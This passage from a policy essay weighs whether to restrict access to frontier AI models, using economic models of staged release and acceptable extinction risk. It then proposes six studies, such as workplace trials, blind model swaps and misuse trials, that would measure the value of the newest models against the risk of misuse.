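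Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both by waiting and by using the technology. They assume that a company can't undo an increase in the scale of its technology, that it may know more than the regulator, and that it may care too little about harm to others. They prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping how far the company can expand in each period and adjusting the cap as new evidence arrives. Of the policies with that guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later. For access to a new model, this might mean admitting 200 organisations, then several thousand, and then everyone, with each step depending on the results of the previous one. A fixed release date would not adjust in this way. The proof does not show how fast the steps should be, which depends on the size of the gain and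 the risk.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for much faster economic growth. His key assumption is how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. The table shows the largest one-time risk worth accepting if AI raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year.

| How quickly extra income loses its value | AI raises only incomes | AI also halves the death rate |
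|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 35% | 57% |
| Quickly | 4.9% | 29% |
| Very quickly | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In the last two rows, money can make people only so well off, so even enormous wealth is not worth much risk of death. Longer lives can justify more risk because they directly offset the chance of losing one. A small change in the risk can also change the result sharply. In a simpler version of his model, where extra income loses its value slowly as people get richer, it is best to use AI for 40 years if each year carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction, but not at all if the risk is 2 per cent.

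Most misuse would fall far short of extinction, so we can't use these percentages to decide whether to restrict Fable 5.2. But the same reasoning applies to smaller disasters that kill people. Even a small risk of mass deaths may be too much if the newest models mainly save office time, but people could reasonably accept a larger risk if the models also help cure diseases. This makes biology filters especially hard to judge, since they may block the most valuable use along with the most dangerous one.

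### Studies that could settle the dispute

Existing studies don't measure most of the inputs to the rule. The table lists six studies that would help and the results that would favour each side.

| Study | Result that would favour restriction | Result that would favour wide access |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment to the current or previous model at work | Output and quality differ by less than 1 per cent after six months | The current model improves output by 5 per cent or more, or leads to valuable new work |
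| Blind swaps between models | People don't notice, and their work is just as good | People redo or give up on more jobs with the older model |
| Payment for a downgrade | Most people accept a few dollars a month | Most people ask for much more than $35 a month |
| Release delays and fallbacks | People finish the same work without the newest model | Projects stall or their results get worse |
| Misuse trial with three groups | The frontier group does much better than the group with a widely available model | The two groups with AI do equally well |
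| Records of defenders' work | Selected defenders get most fixes installed during their head start | Most fixes depend on defenders who were left out |

A long trial at work would correct the main faults of Merali's, which used short tasks and text-only chatbots. A large company could randomly give half its staff the newest model and the other half the model they would be limited to under a restriction, both with the same agentic tools, and follow them for six months. If output varies by about 20 per cent between people, after allowing for their earlier performance, the trial would need about 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 4 per cent difference. Merali had about 24 people per model. Detecting a 1 per cent difference would take about 6,300 in each group, so a small trial that found no difference would not show that the newest model adds nothing. The researchers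 should also record what jobs people take on, because measuring only the time spent on existing tasks would miss new work such as the accountant's first cash-flow forecast.

Blind swaps would need fewer people, since each person would serve as their own comparison. Volunteers would agree in advance that their service might switch between two models from week to week, with the model's name hidden. This would show whether people prefer the newest model for its work or for its label. Some volunteers would recognise a model by its style, so the researchers should ask them to guess which one they had. Long jobs would also complicate the test, because one model might have to finish what the other started.

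The third study would put a price on everything users value about the newest model, including uses that researchers hadn't thought of. Each person names the lowest payment they would accept to give up the model for a month. A computer picks an amount at random. If it is at least as high as the person's figure, they receive that amount and lose the model. Otherwise, they keep it. The best strategy is to answer honestly, because people who ask for too much may miss a payment they would have accepted, and people who ask for too little may lose the model for less than it is worth to them.

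The time saved in the example is worth $35 a month. Answers far above that would suggest that time trials miss a large part of the value. Answers far below it might mean that the benefit is small, or that employees are saving time for an employer who pays for the model. Participants may also misjudge the model's value. Merali's office workers, for example, often made the strongest models' answers worse.

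Developers could learn more from disruptions that happen anyway. A misuse filter scores each request and triggers a fallback when the score passes a threshold. Requests just above and just below the threshold should be very similar, so comparing them would show what users lose when the fallback is triggered. Researchers could check how often users in each group had to ask again, finished the job or complained. Only the developer has the scores, and it would have to share them with outsiders who were free to publish an awkward result. The method measures the loss only near the threshold, where requests are probably more technical than the accountant's. Release delays affect everyone, but short ones reveal little about long projects. Hua's study of the 19 days without Fable 5 couldn't rule out a useful gain.

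Misuse trials need three groups: one with only the internet, one that also has a widely available model, and one that also has a frontier model with its filters off. Most existing trials lack the second group. If the two AI groups did equally well, and far better than the internet-only group, AI would be dangerous, but withholding the newest model would not remove the danger. Spending on defences would then do more good than restricting that model.

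Such trials would have to be large. If 5 per cent of people succeeded with a widely available model and 10 per cent with a frontier model, researchers would need about 430 people in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. Three groups would need about 1,300 people, compared with 153 in the trial by Hong and colleagues. Smaller trials could instead measure progress on separate harmless steps, or recruit people with some training, more of whom would succeed. For hacking, the groups could attack simulated networks with working defences, and these trials would be easier to repeat whenever a new model came out.

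The protection denied to defenders is the least studied part of the rule. Commey lists several figures that nobody has measured, including how long defenders take to turn access into installed protection and how often filters block legitimate security work. For each flaw, developers could record when a defender got access to the model, found the flaw, fixed it and delivered the fix to users. They could also record every refusal that a verified security team appealed, and how long the appeal took. Without dates for the installed fixes, nobody can tell whether giving a few companies the model early protected the public.
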